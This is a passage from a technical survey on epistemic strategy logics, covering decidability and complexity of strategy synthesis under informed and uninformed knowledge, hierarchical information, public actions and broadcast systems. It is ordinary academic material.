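In *Reasoning About Agents That May Know Other Agents' Strategies*, Belardinelli and colleagues use van der Meyden and Wilke's theorem to show that checking SLK sentences is undecidable even in hierarchical games. As shown earlier, SLK can express distributed synthesis in a sentence. Let its specification ψ be an LTL formula with knowledge operators, and let each player in the team be informed of the team's strategies but not the environment's. K then ranges over all the histories that the team's strategies can produce and all the strategies that the environment might use, as in van der Meyden and Wilke's problem. SLK's notion of uniformity is weaker, but as shown earlier, this allows no new plays for a team whose members know exactly the team's strategies. The sentence is therefore true if and only if the team can realise ψ. The game remains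 hierarchical when the environment is included, because the environment can be the player who sees most. An algorithm that checked SLK sentences on hierarchical games would therefore also decide the synthesis problem.

The problem is undecidable even when only one player is informed of strategies. The specification in the reduction contains only K_b, so b has to be informed of a's strategy and his own, but a need not be informed of any.

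Later decidability results for hierarchical games do not contradict this, because the models in these games represent what players learn from actions but not what they could infer from each other's strategies. The games are described in *dynamic epistemic logic*, by a model of what each player knows at the start and by actions that change it. When the conditions and effects of actions mention only basic facts, *Reachability Games in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2019) shows that synthesis is undecidable for a team of two but decidable under hierarchical information. *Dynamic Epistemic Logic Games with Epistemic Temporal Goals* (2020) extends the decidable case to specifications in LTL with knowledge operators, including negated ones.

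## Why synthesis stays decidable when strategies are not known

If player b does not know a's strategy, he considers possible every history that fits his observations, so whether K_b p holds after a given history does not depend on the strategies the designer chooses. In hierarchical games, this makes synthesis decidable again, wherever K occurs in the specification and whether or not it is negated.

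### Settling knowledge before the strategies

In the shown-bit game, let p again be "the bit is 1" and q "a has shown a 1". After a's move, an uninformed b knows q in histories 01 and 11 and knows p in none of the four histories, whatever strategy a uses. Under the informed reading, whether b knows p in 11 depends on a's strategy, so we can't evaluate K_b p there until a's strategy is fixed.

An uninformed designer can therefore add a basic fact k that is true at 01 and 11, and replace K_b q with k throughout the specification. The requirement "b raises his flag exactly when he knows that a has shown a 1" becomes "b raises his flag exactly when k holds", which contains no knowledge operator. The players' observations do not change, so the game stays hierarchical, and van der Meyden and Wilke's automata for LTL can solve it.

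The substitution is easy here because the position still shows everything b has seen. Suppose the rules forbid a from showing a 1 when the bit is 0, and she covers her digit after one round, so that the position then records only the bit. If the bit is 1, b knows it if a showed a 1 but not if she showed a 0, yet both histories end in the same position. The positions then need to include some record of the past. That record has to be finite for the automata to work, although b's observations accumulate forever.

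### Puchala's translation

Puchala sketched his decidability proof in 2010 and gave it in full in his thesis. The proof translates specifications into S1S, a logic that describes a single infinite sequence. An S1S formula can refer to the order of steps and quantify over steps and sets of steps. Büchi proved in 1962 that S1S formulas define exactly the sets of sequences that finite automata can recognise.

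The translation turns a specification into an S1S formula about the sequence of positions in a play:

1. Basic facts become statements about the position at step x, and temporal operators become statements about later steps. For example, "next φ" holds at x if φ holds at x + 1.
2. K_b φ at step x concerns other plays, but sets of steps can represent another play. For each position v, let X_v be the set of steps at which the other play is at v.
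3. The formula for K_b φ quantifies over all such families of sets. It requires φ to hold at x in the other play whenever every step is in exactly one set, consecutive steps follow the rules, and the other play has looked the same to b up to x.

For any specification of this kind, a finite automaton can therefore recognise the plays that satisfy it. Synthesis in hierarchical games is decidable for every winning condition that such an automaton can check, so it is decidable for these specifications. The translation also works if K describes the knowledge of a player who cannot count the steps.

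The formula has to refer to positions, because basic facts alone do not determine what the player knows. Puchala gives an example with three starting positions. From the first two, p becomes true one step later, and from the third it never does. The player can tell the first position from the others but cannot tell the second from the third. The plays from the first two positions have the same basic facts at every step, yet in the play from the first she knows that p will become true, and in the play from the second she does not.

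The same translation does not work for the informed reading. In step 3, the other play would also have to follow the players' strategies. But the formula describes only the actual play, which does not show what the strategies prescribe after other histories.

### A strategy logic with uninformed knowledge

Maubert and Murano proved a more general theorem in 2018, for a logic they call Epistemic Strategy Logic (ESL). ESL adds knowledge operators to the Strategy Logic with imperfect information of Berthon and colleagues. ESL has the usual "and", "or", "not", "next" and "until", along with the following operators.

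| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ⟨⟨x⟩⟩^o φ | There is a strategy x, uniform for observation o, such that φ holds |
| (a, x) φ | φ holds once player a adopts x |
| (a, ?) φ | φ holds once player a drops her strategy |
| A ψ | ψ holds in every outcome of the strategies in use |
| K_a φ | φ holds after every history that a cannot tell from the present one |

An observation o is an equivalence relation on positions, relating those that look the same. We write x^o for "for every strategy x that is uniform for o". In ordinary Strategy Logic, every player must have a strategy before a temporal operator can apply, so a formula about an unpredictable environment has to quantify over the environment's strategies. In ESL, each such quantifier would need an observation, and that observation might break the hierarchy or change what a player sees and therefore knows. With the outcome quantifier A, the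 environment doesn't need a strategy.

Let a₁, …, aₙ be the team, with observations o₁, …, oₙ. The sentence for distributed synthesis is

⟨⟨x₁⟩⟩^o₁ … ⟨⟨xₙ⟩⟩^oₙ (a₁, x₁) … (aₙ, xₙ) A ψ

Checking arbitrary ESL sentences is undecidable because ESL can express distributed synthesis for players with incomparable views. Maubert and Murano therefore restrict both the knowledge operator K and the strategy quantifiers.

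A knowledge formula K_a φ is *free* if φ does not refer to strategies chosen outside φ. Precisely, wherever A occurs in φ, a quantifier inside φ must have introduced the strategy of every player who has one at that point. The next table lists the paper's three examples, evaluated at the start of the valve game, where player a can open or shut a valve and p means the valve is open.

| Formula | Meaning | Free? | Valve game |
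|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨x⟩⟩^o (a, x) K_a A next p | For some strategy, a knows while using it that p comes next | no | true |
| ⟨⟨x⟩⟩^o (a, x) K_a (a, ?) A next p | a knows that p comes next whatever anyone does | yes | false |
| ⟨⟨x⟩⟩^o (a, x) K_a ⟨⟨y⟩⟩^o (a, y) A next p | a knows that she has a strategy that makes p come next | yes | true |

The first formula is true only because of the fixed-assignment inconsistency described earlier. Free formulas avoid this inconsistency because nothing inside K depends on the strategies chosen outside it.

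An ESL sentence and a game form a *hierarchical instance* if every K in the sentence is free and the observation relation of each strategy quantifier is at least as fine as those of the quantifiers that enclose it. Formally, if ⟨⟨y⟩⟩^o′ occurs inside ⟨⟨x⟩⟩^o, then ∼_o′ ⊆ ∼_o. Maubert and Murano's main theorem is that an algorithm can decide, for every hierarchical instance, whether the sentence is true in the game.

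The hierarchy applies only to strategy quantifiers, so the formula can mention the knowledge of players who are never assigned a strategy, whatever they see. For example, a designer can require that neither of two eavesdroppers learns a secret, even if each sees something the other does not.

### What the theorem gives for synthesis

Maubert and Murano apply the theorem to specifications in which a formula inside K can quantify over possible futures. "In every continuation" becomes (a₁, ?) … (aₙ, ?) A, which releases all the players from their strategies and then quantifies over every continuation the rules allow. All such knowledge formulas are free. If the game is hierarchical, with a₁ seeing least, the sentence that expresses synthesis is a hierarchical instance, so uninformed synthesis is decidable.

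Puchala's specifications use linear time, in which K_a φ means that φ holds in every continuation of every history that a considers possible. A robot's specification can express that the robot knows it will reach its charger, or that it considers this possible. With quantifiers over futures, the specification can also express that the robot knows it can still reach the charger, meaning that every history it considers possible has a continuation that leads there.

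Specifications can also quantify over new strategies. Maubert and Murano give this example:

eventually K_aₙ (a₁, ?) … (aₙ, ?) ⟨⟨x⟩⟩^oₙ (aₙ, x) A always K_aₙ p

At some point, the best-informed player must know that she could switch to a strategy guaranteeing that she knows p from then on, whatever the others did. The same requirement for a less informed player is not a hierarchical instance, because the quantifier for her new strategy would have a coarser observation than the enclosing quantifier for aₙ.

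The secrecy specification "always (not K_b p and not K_b not p)" is now decidable, although the theorem for positive specifications does not cover it under the informed reading. The algorithm may return a strategy that reveals the secret to an informed b. But any strategy that hides the secret from an informed b also hides it from an uninformed one, so if the algorithm finds that no strategy exists, the informed problem has no solution either.

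### From a game to a labelled tree

The proof of the main theorem translates the game into an infinite tree and the sentence into a formula about that tree:

1. *Split the positions into components.* If the sentence uses the observations o₁, …, oₘ, a position v becomes the tuple ([v]₁, …, [v]ₘ, v), where [v]ᵢ is the set of positions that look like v under oᵢ. Observing the game with oᵢ then means reading the i-th component.
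2. *Unfold the game.* The nodes of the tree are all the histories that the rules allow, and the children of a node are its one-step continuations.
3. *Write strategies as labels.* For each action c, a node has the label c_x if the strategy x prescribes c after that history. "There is a strategy x with observation o" becomes "there is a way to place these labels so that every node has exactly one, and nodes that look the same under o have the same one".
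4. *Translate A ψ* as "ψ holds on every branch from here on which the players who have strategies do what their labels prescribe".
5. *Translate (a, x)* as an operator that gives a the observation belonging to x, and leave K_a as it is.

The result is a formula of quantified CTL* with imperfect information and knowledge. CTL* is a temporal logic that can quantify over the branches of a tree, and its quantified version can also quantify over ways of labeling the tree.

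Both restrictions carry over to the translated formula. Each quantifier over labels reads at least the components that the quantifiers around it read, because the translation lets a strategy with observation oᵢ also read the components of all coarser observations, which gives it no new information. Free knowledge formulas become formulas K_a φ that mention no label placed by a quantifier outside K_a φ. For example, in "there is a way to place the label r such that K_a r and K_a s", K_a s is free and K_a r is not.

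The labels mark the tree without removing any nodes. In the shown-bit game, the truthful strategy puts the label "show 1" on the node for bit 1, but the node 10, where a shows a 0, stays in the tree. The operator A does not range over the branch through 10, because a breaks her strategy there, but the range of K_b still includes 10, as the uninformed reading requires.

### What a finite machine has to remember

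The tree automata from the hierarchical procedure can handle everything in the translated formula except K, whose truth depends on other branches. So each copy of an automaton carries a finite summary of what the players know.

For one player and unnested knowledge operators, the summary is her *information set*, the set of positions the game may be in. *Changing Observations in Epistemic Temporal Logic* (Barrière, Maubert and colleagues, 2018) gives the update rule. If *I* is the current set and the game moves to position *s*, the new set contains the positions that can follow some position in *I* and look the same to her as *s*. The update does not depend on the earlier history or on how many histories lead to each position.

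If the specification contains K_b K_a p, the summary must also include what b thinks a may know. Van der Meyden introduced *k-trees* for this purpose in 1998. They are defined step by step:

- A 0-tree is a position.
- A (k + 1)-tree consists of the current position and, for each player, the set of k-trees that belong to the histories she considers possible.

A k-tree is enough to evaluate formulas in which knowledge operators are nested up to k deep. Suppose the history in the shown-bit game is 11. Its 1-tree contains the position 11, the set {11} for a and the set {01, 11} for b. Its 2-tree contains, for b, the 1-trees of both 01 and 11. In the 1-tree of 01, a's set is {01}, where the bit is 0, so K_b K_a p fails. But a's set contains only one position in both 1-trees, so b knows that a knows the bit's value.

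We update a k-tree by applying the rule for information sets at each level. The new k-tree depends only on the old one and the new position, and there are finitely many k-trees for any fixed k, so a finite machine can keep track of the current one.

Such a finite summary was impossible in the reduction from counter machines, because a could act differently after two histories that ended in the same position. Under the uninformed reading, two such histories always have the same continuations, because every continuation that the rules allow counts.

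An automaton that has the k-tree at its current node must still check whether φ holds after each history that b considers possible, and it cannot jump to those nodes. Maubert and Murano observe that if K_b φ is free, the automaton can evaluate φ from its current node. The truth of φ then does not depend on the labels placed from outside, and without those labels the part of the tree below a history depends only on the rules and the position where the history ends. The automaton can therefore start from the positions and knowledge recorded in the k-tree and simulate the rest of the game.

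The rest of the procedure is similar to the one for LTL. The algorithm eliminates the quantifiers over labels from the inside out, just as it eliminated players starting with the best-informed one. It then checks whether the final automaton accepts the game tree.

### The cost

Maubert and Murano's problem is nonelementary, as hierarchical synthesis already is without K. The strategy quantifiers are one cause. Without K, Berthon and colleagues measure the difficulty of a sentence by its *simulation depth*, which reflects how often the procedure has to convert an alternating automaton into a nondeterministic one. For sentences of simulation depth at most k, the problem is complete for (k + 1)-EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in time bounded by a tower of k + 1 exponentials.

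Nested knowledge is the other cause, because each level of a k-tree consists of sets of trees from the level below. If we add to the shown-bit game a start position where the environment sets the bit, the game has 7 positions. With two players there are at most 7 · 2¹⁴ = 114,688 possible 1-trees, and the bound for 2-trees has about 69,000 digits. Only 7 of either kind occur in this game, one for each position, so the bound is not very informative for small examples.

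The growth is nevertheless unavoidable in the worst case. *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* (2024) determines the exact complexity of checking a finite system for players with perfect recall. It depends on the *alternation depth*, the number of times nested knowledge operators switch from one player to another, counting the first operator as 1. K_a not K_a p has depth 1, and K_b K_a p has depth 2. For depth at most k, where k is at least 1, the problem is complete for (k − 1)-EXPSPACE, so the memory required can be a tower of k − 1 exponentials. At depth 1, polynomial space is enough, as it is for plain LTL. Checking is the special case of uninformed synthesis in which the team has no choices to make, so synthesis is at least as hard.

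### Players who change what they see

In ESL, a player who adopts a strategy with observation o starts observing the game with o. This can model a program that gains access to variables that were hidden from it, or a robot that loses a sensor. Defining knowledge then requires an *observation record*, a list of pairs (o, n), each meaning that the player switched to observation o at step n. Two histories look the same to her if they have the same length and, at every step, their positions look the same under each observation she used at that step.

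Barrière and colleagues illustrate this with a system that has two levels of security clearance. In simplified form, the system takes one of three paths, and the secret p is true only at the end of the middle one:

- With the first clearance, a user cannot tell the middle path from the left one. She can tell both from the right one after the first step, but not at the end.
- With the second clearance, a user cannot tell the middle path from the right one, but she can see at the end whether the system took the left one.

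Neither clearance alone ever reveals the secret, but a user who starts with the first clearance and switches to the second at the end can learn it. If the system took the middle path, she remembers from the first step that it did not take the right one, and now she sees that it did not take the left one either, so she knows p. Checking each clearance separately would not detect this leak.

The automata can handle such changes because a switch only removes possibilities from the summary. When a player in position s switches to o, her information set keeps only the positions that look like s under o. In a k-tree, the same update applies wherever that player's knowledge occurs. Barrière and colleagues assume that everyone notices when a player switches, because otherwise the others could have false beliefs about what she knows, and K would no longer mean knowledge.

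A strategy with observation o has to be uniform only for o, even if the player who adopts it remembers more from before. Maubert and Murano point out that this does not make her forget anything. She adopts the strategy after a particular history ρ, and only continuations of ρ matter from then on. Since they all begin with ρ, two of them look the same to her if and only if they look the same under o after ρ.

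### Players with objectives of their own

In *rational synthesis*, the players have a common goal ψ_g, but each player aᵢ also has an objective ψᵢ of her own and may abandon the strategy that the designer gave her. The designer therefore wants strategies that achieve ψ_g and form a Nash equilibrium, in which no player whose objective fails could achieve it by switching alone. In ESL, the sentence again begins with quantifiers and bindings for all the players, followed by

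A ψ_g, and for every i: y^oᵢ ((aᵢ, y) A ψᵢ → A ψᵢ)

Even if the game is hierarchical, this is not a hierarchical instance, because the quantifier for a₁'s new strategy y has the coarse observation o₁ but is inside the quantifier for xₙ, which has the finer observation oₙ. Maubert and Murano solve this by giving y perfect information, with an argument that Berthon and colleagues had used for Nash equilibria. Perfect information is at least as fine as any other observation, so the new sentence is a hierarchical instance.

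The replacement seems to make equilibria harder to achieve, since a player who sees everything has more ways to deviate. It does not, for the following reason:

1. Every player has a deterministic strategy and there is no separate environment, so once aᵢ has switched to y there is exactly one outcome, π.
2. Let y′ be the strategy that ignores all observations and, in each round, takes the action that y takes in that round of π. Since aᵢ can count the rounds, y′ is uniform for every observation.
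3. If aᵢ uses y′ instead of y, the play is still π, because the other players see the same things and respond in the same way.

A player who could gain by deviating with perfect information could therefore gain just as much without it. In the game with two hidden coins, suppose that player 1 always chooses heads and player 2 wants the coins to match. If he could see her coin, he could copy it, but he can get the same result by always choosing heads.

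The argument would fail if part of the environment remained unpredictable, because the new strategy would then have many outcomes and perfect information could help the player respond to each. Berthon and colleagues also study a variant in which the environment's components choose strategies in response to the system's, and there they assume that the environment is at least as well informed as the system.

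Maubert and Murano state their theorem for objectives that may contain K, and for such objectives the replacement needs one more step. In ESL, a player who adopts a strategy with perfect observation also gains perfect observation. A player whose objective is "eventually K_aᵢ p" could therefore achieve it by deviating in any play where p becomes true, even if she could never see p with her own observation. The designer can avoid this by adding a spectator for each player, who sees what that player originally saw and whose actions have no effect, and writing the objectives in terms of what the spectators know. Under the uninformed reading, two people who see the same things know the same things, so the objectives keep their meaning.

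### What free formulas leave out

The theorem requires every K to be free, so a sentence in the decidable fragment cannot describe what a player knows about the future effects of her present strategy. Recording her past actions in the positions does not remove this limit, because "a knows that her strategy will succeed" refers to a strategy chosen outside K.

For the same reason, the fragment cannot express that a player knows *which* strategy to use. Consider the version of the shown-bit game in which b guesses the bit after seeing the digit, and let w mean that he has guessed right. The two formulas below differ only in the order of K_b and the quantifier:

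- K_b ⟨⟨x⟩⟩^o (b, x) A next w
- ⟨⟨x⟩⟩^o K_b (b, x) A next w

The first is free, and it is true after every digit. Guessing 0 succeeds if the bit is 0, and guessing 1 succeeds if it is 1, so b knows that some strategy works. The second has a K that is not free. It requires one strategy that works after every history b considers possible, which is what a designer would normally mean by "b knows how to win". It is false because a uniform strategy makes the same guess after 00 as after 10.

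ESL also has no operator for common knowledge. Adding one would cause problems even for checking a given system, without synthesis. Puchala reports that van der Meyden and Shilov proved it undecidable whether a finite system with two synchronous players satisfies a specification with "until" and common knowledge.

Allowing knowledge formulas that are not free would make even the hierarchical problem undecidable, at least in the quantified logic that the proof uses. Take the sentence for distributed synthesis after its translation, and add a quantifier with perfect observation that places a label d on exactly those nodes that the strategies can produce. A formula can enforce this. The root has the label d, and any other node has it if its parent does and the players' labels allow the step between them. Then

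K_b A (always d → φ)

means that φ holds in every play that looks the same to b so far and follows the strategies throughout, which is informed knowledge. The quantifiers are still hierarchical, because the new one sees everything and stands inside all the others. An algorithm for such formulas would therefore decide informed synthesis for hierarchical games, which van der Meyden and Wilke proved undecidable. Only the label d inside K separates this formula from the decidable fragment.

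## Public actions make synthesis decidable even when strategies are known

The counter-machine proof works because a blind player can confuse more and more histories as the game goes on. This cannot happen if all players see every action and the game is deterministic after the start. Synthesis is then decidable under the informed reading for any number of players, even if they do not form a hierarchy.

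*Reasoning About Agents That May Know Other Agents’ Strategies* proves that an algorithm can check every SLK sentence on games with public actions. The proof relies on two facts:

1. Transitions are deterministic, so an initial position and a sequence of joint actions determine a history.
2. If two histories look the same to a player, they contain the same sequence of joint actions, because she would have noticed any difference.

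A player can therefore be uncertain only about where the game began. If there are k initial positions, she confuses a history with at most k − 1 others, however long the game lasts. Players can still observe positions in arbitrarily different ways, so Berthon and colleagues call public actions an assumption orthogonal to hierarchical information.

Both earlier undecidability proofs need hidden moves. In the proof for LTL, the environment sends each player a private signal, which public actions would reveal to both. *Verification of Broadcasting Multi-Agent Systems against an Epistemic Strategy Logic* (Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2017) attributes the undecidability to the combination of two assumptions, that two players have incomparable views and that a third can communicate with them privately. Public actions remove only the second. In the counter-machine proof, the blind player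 does not notice when the environment moves the game from "spawn" to "stable". If he noticed, he could tell the histories apart, and they would no longer jointly represent a number.

### One node for all the histories a player confuses

The procedure works on a tree whose nodes are the finite sequences of joint actions. A node x stands for all histories with its action sequence, one for each initial position v. In the shown-bit game, the root stands for the histories bit 0 and bit 1. Its child for "show 1" stands for 01 and 11, and its child for "show 0" stands for 00 and 10.

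In the trees used for hierarchical games, histories that b confuses can lie on different branches. Here they share a node, and a finite label can describe them all. Let V₀ be the set of initial positions. Each node has labels of four kinds:

- the last joint action
- a function ν from V₀ to positions, which gives the current position for each initial one
- for each strategy variable s, a *local strategy* τ from V₀ to actions, which gives the action that s prescribes in each of the node's histories
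- for each player a, a *local observation relation* ≈_a on V₀, where v ≈_a u means that a cannot tell the history that began in v from the one that began in u.

The rules of the game fix the first two labels. The strategy quantifiers choose the local strategies, and these determine the observation relations. At the root of the shown-bit game, for example, the truthful strategy maps bit 0 to "show 0" and bit 1 to "show 1".

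### Ruling out initial positions

At the root, v ≈_a u holds if a cannot tell the positions v and u apart. Suppose the players then take the joint action α. Let τ_c be player c's local strategy at the old node and ν the position function at the new one. At the new node, v ≈_a u holds if three conditions are met:

1. v ≈_a u held at the old node.
2. a cannot tell ν(v) from ν(u).
3. For every player c in A_a, both τ_c(v) and τ_c(u) are the action that c took in α.

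The third condition expresses the informed reading. If A_a is empty, it has no effect, and the rule yields the uninformed relation.

Suppose that player a is truthful, player b is informed of a's strategy, and a shows a 1. Before a's move, b could not tell bit 0 from bit 1, so every pair of initial positions meets the first condition.

| Initial positions | Current positions | Look the same to b? | Would a show 1 from both? | Informed relation | Uninformed relation |
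|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bit 1 and bit 1 | 11 and 11 | yes | yes | keeps the pair | keeps the pair |
| bit 0 and bit 1 | 01 and 11 | yes | no | drops the pair | keeps the pair |
| bit 0 and bit 0 | 01 and 01 | yes | no | drops the pair | keeps the pair |

If the bit is 1, an informed b considers only bit 1 possible at the start, so K_b p holds. An uninformed b still considers both bits possible, so K_b p fails. The informed relation now relates bit 0 to nothing, not even itself, because a truthful player never produces the history 01. If a instead always shows 1, she shows it from either position, so the informed relation keeps all the pairs, as the uninformed one does.

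The first condition ensures that a pair dropped from the relation never returns. The update uses only the labels at the old node and its child, so a finite machine can check that every step is correct.

### Translating the sentence

The procedure turns an SLK sentence into a formula of quantified CTL* about this tree. The translation keeps track of the initial position v from which the current history began:

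- *A basic fact* holds if it is true at the position ν(v).
- *"There is a strategy s"* becomes "there is a way to give every node exactly one local strategy for s". If the game has m actions and k initial positions, there are mᵏ local strategies to choose from.
- *A group binding* places the observation relations on the tree, requires them to be correct at the root and after every update, and tests the strategies for uniformity. A strategy is uniform for a if τ(v) = τ(u) at every node where v ≈_a u. Angle and square brackets work as before.
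- *"Next φ"* means that φ holds at the child for the joint action that the local strategies prescribe for v. "Until" follows the path of such children.
- *K_a φ* means that φ holds for every initial position u with v ≈_a u, whatever strategies the players outside A_a use. If φ contains further knowledge operators, their relations must fit these other strategies.

With public actions, the test for uniformity compares entries within a single label, so every quantifier can depend on the whole tree, and ordinary quantified CTL*, without imperfect information, is enough. In hierarchical games, the test compares labels at different nodes, which is why Maubert and Murano needed nested observations. Laroussinie and Markey (2014) showed that an algorithm can check quantified CTL* formulas on *regular* trees, which have only finitely many different subtrees. The game's tree is regular because the game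 has finitely many positions.

SLK evaluates a sentence from one given initial position, whereas a designer usually wants strategies that work from every one. If b had to guess the bit without any signal from a, the sentence "b has a strategy for guessing right" would be true whether the bit was 0 or 1, but each case would need a different strategy. The designer can solve this by adding a spectator c, who sees no positions and is informed of exactly the team's strategies, and replacing the specification ψ with K_c ψ, evaluated at the start. At that point c considers every initial position and every environment strategy possible, so the team's strategies must work for all of them. The theorem thus covers synthesis from LTL specifications with knowledge operators, including negated ones.

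### What can remain hidden

Only the first of the two facts depends on deterministic transitions. If a joint action could lead to several positions, one initial position and one sequence of actions could produce many histories. The number of histories could grow with every round, so a finite label could no longer list them. Treating chance as another player does not help, because its choices would then be actions, which everyone sees.

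In a game with public actions, the only information that can be hidden is therefore what was settled before play began. A player can still learn things later that others do not. In a card game, for example, the initial position can include the order of the whole deck, and the rules can let only one player look at each card as it is drawn. But the game has finitely many positions, so players cannot keep gaining new private information forever. Matching pennies with hidden coins does not have public actions, because neither player sees the other's choice.

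### Broadcast systems

Van der Meyden and Wilke had already proved a similar result in 2005. It confirmed a conjecture that van der Meyden and Vardi had made in addition to their one about hierarchical games, that synthesis from LTL with knowledge operators is decidable for *broadcast* systems. A position in a broadcast system consists of a shared state and a private state for each player. Only the player sees her private state, and only her actions change it. The shared state depends on everyone's actions, including the environment's, and all players make the same observation of it. Components that communicate over a shared bus are an example.

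The proof replaces the team with a single player c:

1. Let each player observe her private state only at the start. She loses nothing, because her strategy is deterministic. From her first private state and the common observations, she can work out what she has done since and hence what her private state is now.
2. The players now differ only in their initial private states. Let c see just the common observations. In every round, c chooses for each player i a function from i's possible initial private states to actions, and the game applies it to the actual one.
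3. Replace K_i φ by a formula about c's knowledge. For every possible initial private state x of player i, it says: if i started in x, then c knows that φ holds if i started in x.

The functions in step 2 play the same role as SLK's local strategies. In the shown-bit game, a's private state is the bit, the shared state is the digit, and b has no private information. At the start, c chooses one of the four functions from bits to digits. If c chooses the truthful one and then sees a 1, c knows that the bit is 1, because that function would have shown a 0 if the bit were 0. K_b p becomes K_c p. Because c's knowledge of her own strategy replaces the players' knowledge of each other's strategies, van der Meyden and Vardi's single-player algorithm can solve the problem.

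Van der Meyden and Wilke's proof depends on the strategies being deterministic and common knowledge, and on the private states developing deterministically. If the players received independent private inputs during play, synthesis would be undecidable even for LTL, because a specification could require every broadcast to be trivial. The players would then be isolated from each other, as in Pnueli and Rosner's undecidable case.

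Belardinelli and colleagues showed in 2017 that neither broadcast systems nor games with public actions include the other.

| | Broadcast system | Game with public actions |
|---|---|---|
| Players' actions | may be hidden, apart from what the common observation reveals | visible to all |
| Environment's moves | may be hidden, but from all players equally | visible to all |
| What only one player sees | her private state, which only her own actions change | any part of the position, which anyone's actions may change |

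Broadcast systems therefore allow hidden chance events during play, as long as no player sees more of them than another. In games with public actions, one player can show a second player a card while a third sees only that she has shown it.

### Earlier results under the uninformed reading

Belardinelli, Lomuscio, Murano and Rubin studied public actions in three papers before SLK, using the uninformed reading. The first adds knowledge operators to ATL*, a version of ATL that allows arbitrary combinations of temporal operators. They proved that checking formulas of the extended logic on games with public actions is 2EXPTIME-complete, as it is for ATL* with perfect information. Their histories contain only positions, so they define public actions differently. They require that if a player cannot tell two positions apart and the players take different joint actions in them, she can tell the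 resulting positions apart.

For each subformula and each initial position, the algorithm constructs a finite automaton that reads a sequence of joint actions and accepts if the subformula holds afterwards. For K_a φ, the automaton simulates the automata for φ from all initial positions at once and stores the set of initial positions that player a has not yet ruled out. It removes an initial position when the position reached from it looks different to a from the actual current position, but never because of a strategy. The algorithm can therefore construct the automaton before it looks for strategies.

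The language also has an operator for common knowledge. With public actions, this operator does not cause the undecidability mentioned earlier. Common knowledge depends on chains of histories in which, at each step, some player cannot tell one history from the next, and every such chain stays within a single node.

*Verification of Broadcasting Multi-Agent Systems against an Epistemic Strategy Logic* extends the result to a strategy logic with knowledge operators. Checking is decidable but nonelementary, as it already is for Strategy Logic with perfect information. The algorithm also solves rational synthesis for objectives that mention knowledge, and if an equilibrium exists, it can compute one made of finite-state strategies. *Verification of multi-agent systems with public actions against strategy logic* (Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2020) shows that checking remains decidable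 when formulas can state that two strategies are equal.

The first paper claims its language can express van der Meyden and Wilke's synthesis problem. However, it restates the problem with K ranging over all plays of the game, so the reduction solves the uninformed version.

One of the paper's own examples also needs the informed reading. In the muddy children puzzle, each child can see whether the others have mud on their foreheads but cannot see her own. In each round the father, who sees everyone, announces either that at least one child is muddy or that none is. Belardinelli and colleagues say that the formula "the father has a strategy such that eventually every child knows whether she is muddy" is true. In their strategy, he announces "at least one" in round i exactly when child i is muddy.

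Under their clause for K, the formula is false. If two initial positions differ only in child i's forehead, the rules allow the father to make either announcement in both, so she can never rule out either position, whatever she hears. If the children know the father's strategy, the SLK update removes one of the two positions in round i, because he would have made the other announcement there.

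## Treating strategies as part of the system's state

In SLK, the sets A_a fix in advance who knows whose strategy. In *An Epistemic Strategy Logic*, Huang and van der Meyden (2018) let the formula specify this instead. They include each player's strategy in the system's state, alongside what the player sees, so that a knowledge operator can refer to either. When Maubert and Murano published their own Epistemic Strategy Logic, they listed this logic among five others with the same name.

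### States that record strategies

The model starts from positions, joint actions and an observation function O_i for each player i. A joint action may lead to several positions. A strategy for i gives the set of actions that i may take at each position, regardless of the history. It is uniform if it gives the same set at all positions where i has the same observation.

Let Σ be a set of joint strategies. In the *strategy space* of a game, a state consists of a position s and a joint strategy α from Σ. A run begins at any initial position with any α in Σ, follows α from then on, and never changes it. One system therefore contains the runs of every joint strategy in Σ. Each state has the following components:

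- i, what player i sees
- σ(i), the strategy that player i is using
- e, the position itself.

The formulas are

φ ::= p | not φ | φ or φ | next φ | φ until φ | A φ | D_G φ | C_G φ | ∃x φ | e_i(x)

where G is a set of components, A φ means that φ holds in every continuation, and C_G expresses common knowledge. The key clause is the one for D_G:

*D_G φ holds at a point of a run if φ holds at every point of every run at which all the components in G have the same values.*

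Logicians call D_G *distributed knowledge*, meaning what the members of G would know if they pooled their information. Since G can include strategies, which can't know things, Huang and van der Meyden suggest reading D_G φ as "φ is deducible from the components in G". K_i is short for D_{i}.

In the shown-bit game, let Σ contain all four of a's strategies, and suppose a is truthful and shows a 1. K_b p is false, because a run in which a always shows 1 can reach 01, which looks the same to b as the actual state. D_{b,σ(a)} p is true, because no run with the truthful strategy reaches 01. The uninformed and informed readings are now two operators of one language, and an intermediate reading adds the strategies of only some players.

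The clause also avoids the inconsistency that a fixed assignment causes, since every run that D_G quantifies over includes its own strategies and the future they produce. In matching pennies, before anyone moves, K_1 "the coins will match" is false, but D_{1,σ(1),σ(2)} "the coins will match" is true whenever the two strategies lead to a match.

The last two operators compare states. ∃x φ means that φ holds here for some choice of a state x in the system, and e_i(x) means that component i has the same value here as in x. For example,

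∃x (e_σ(a)(x) and K_b e_σ(a)(x))

means that b knows which strategy a is using. The first part requires x to contain a's actual strategy, and the second requires every state that b considers possible to contain it too.

A formula can also switch a player to a new strategy, because "not D_G not φ" means that φ holds at some point that agrees with the present one on G. In the version of the game where b guesses the bit, let w again mean that he has guessed right. After a has shown a digit, consider

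not D_{e,σ(a)} not D_{b,σ(a),σ(b)} next w

The outer operator keeps the position and a's strategy fixed and chooses a strategy for b. The inner one requires that strategy to succeed at every point b could not rule out if he knew both strategies. The formula is true if a is truthful and false if she always shows 1.

### An encryptor that may leak the secret

Huang and van der Meyden's main example has four players:

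- The sender has a secret bit s.
- The encryptor sees s and a key bit k, and writes one bit on a public channel.
- The receiver sees k and the channel.
- The attacker sees only the channel.

Only the encryptor acts. He can write s ⊕ k, which is 0 if s and k are equal and 1 if they differ, or he can write the opposite. All four combinations of s and k are possible at the start. There are two requirements, where "att", "rcv", "snd" and "enc" stand for the players:

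- *Secrecy:* always not ∃x K_att not e_snd(x). The attacker can never rule out a value of the secret.
- *Delivery:* eventually ∃x K_rcv e_snd(x). The receiver learns the secret.

Suppose first that Σ contains only the strategy of always writing s ⊕ k, so everyone knows it. Flipping both s and k leaves the channel unchanged, so the attacker considers both values of s possible. The receiver recovers s by combining the channel with k, so both requirements hold.

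Now suppose the only strategy in Σ is to write s ⊕ k when k is 0 and its opposite when k is 1. This strategy always writes s. The receiver still learns the secret, but so does the attacker, who can read it off the channel.

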